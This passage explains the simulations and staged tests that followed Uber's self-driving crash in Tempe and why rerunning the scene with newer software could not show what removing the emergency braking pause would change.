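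Uber also simulated the Tempe scene with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests the newer software would have prevented the crash, but it does not show the effect of removing the pause, because the car braked too early to reach the emergency in which the old software paused. To measure that effect, Uber would have had to change only the pause setting and include scenes in which the hazard appeared late.

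Recordings alone are not enough for such tests, because they cannot show what would have happened if the new software had kept driving where the old software stopped. Staged tests can provide this information. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, with its emergency braking switched on, either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.
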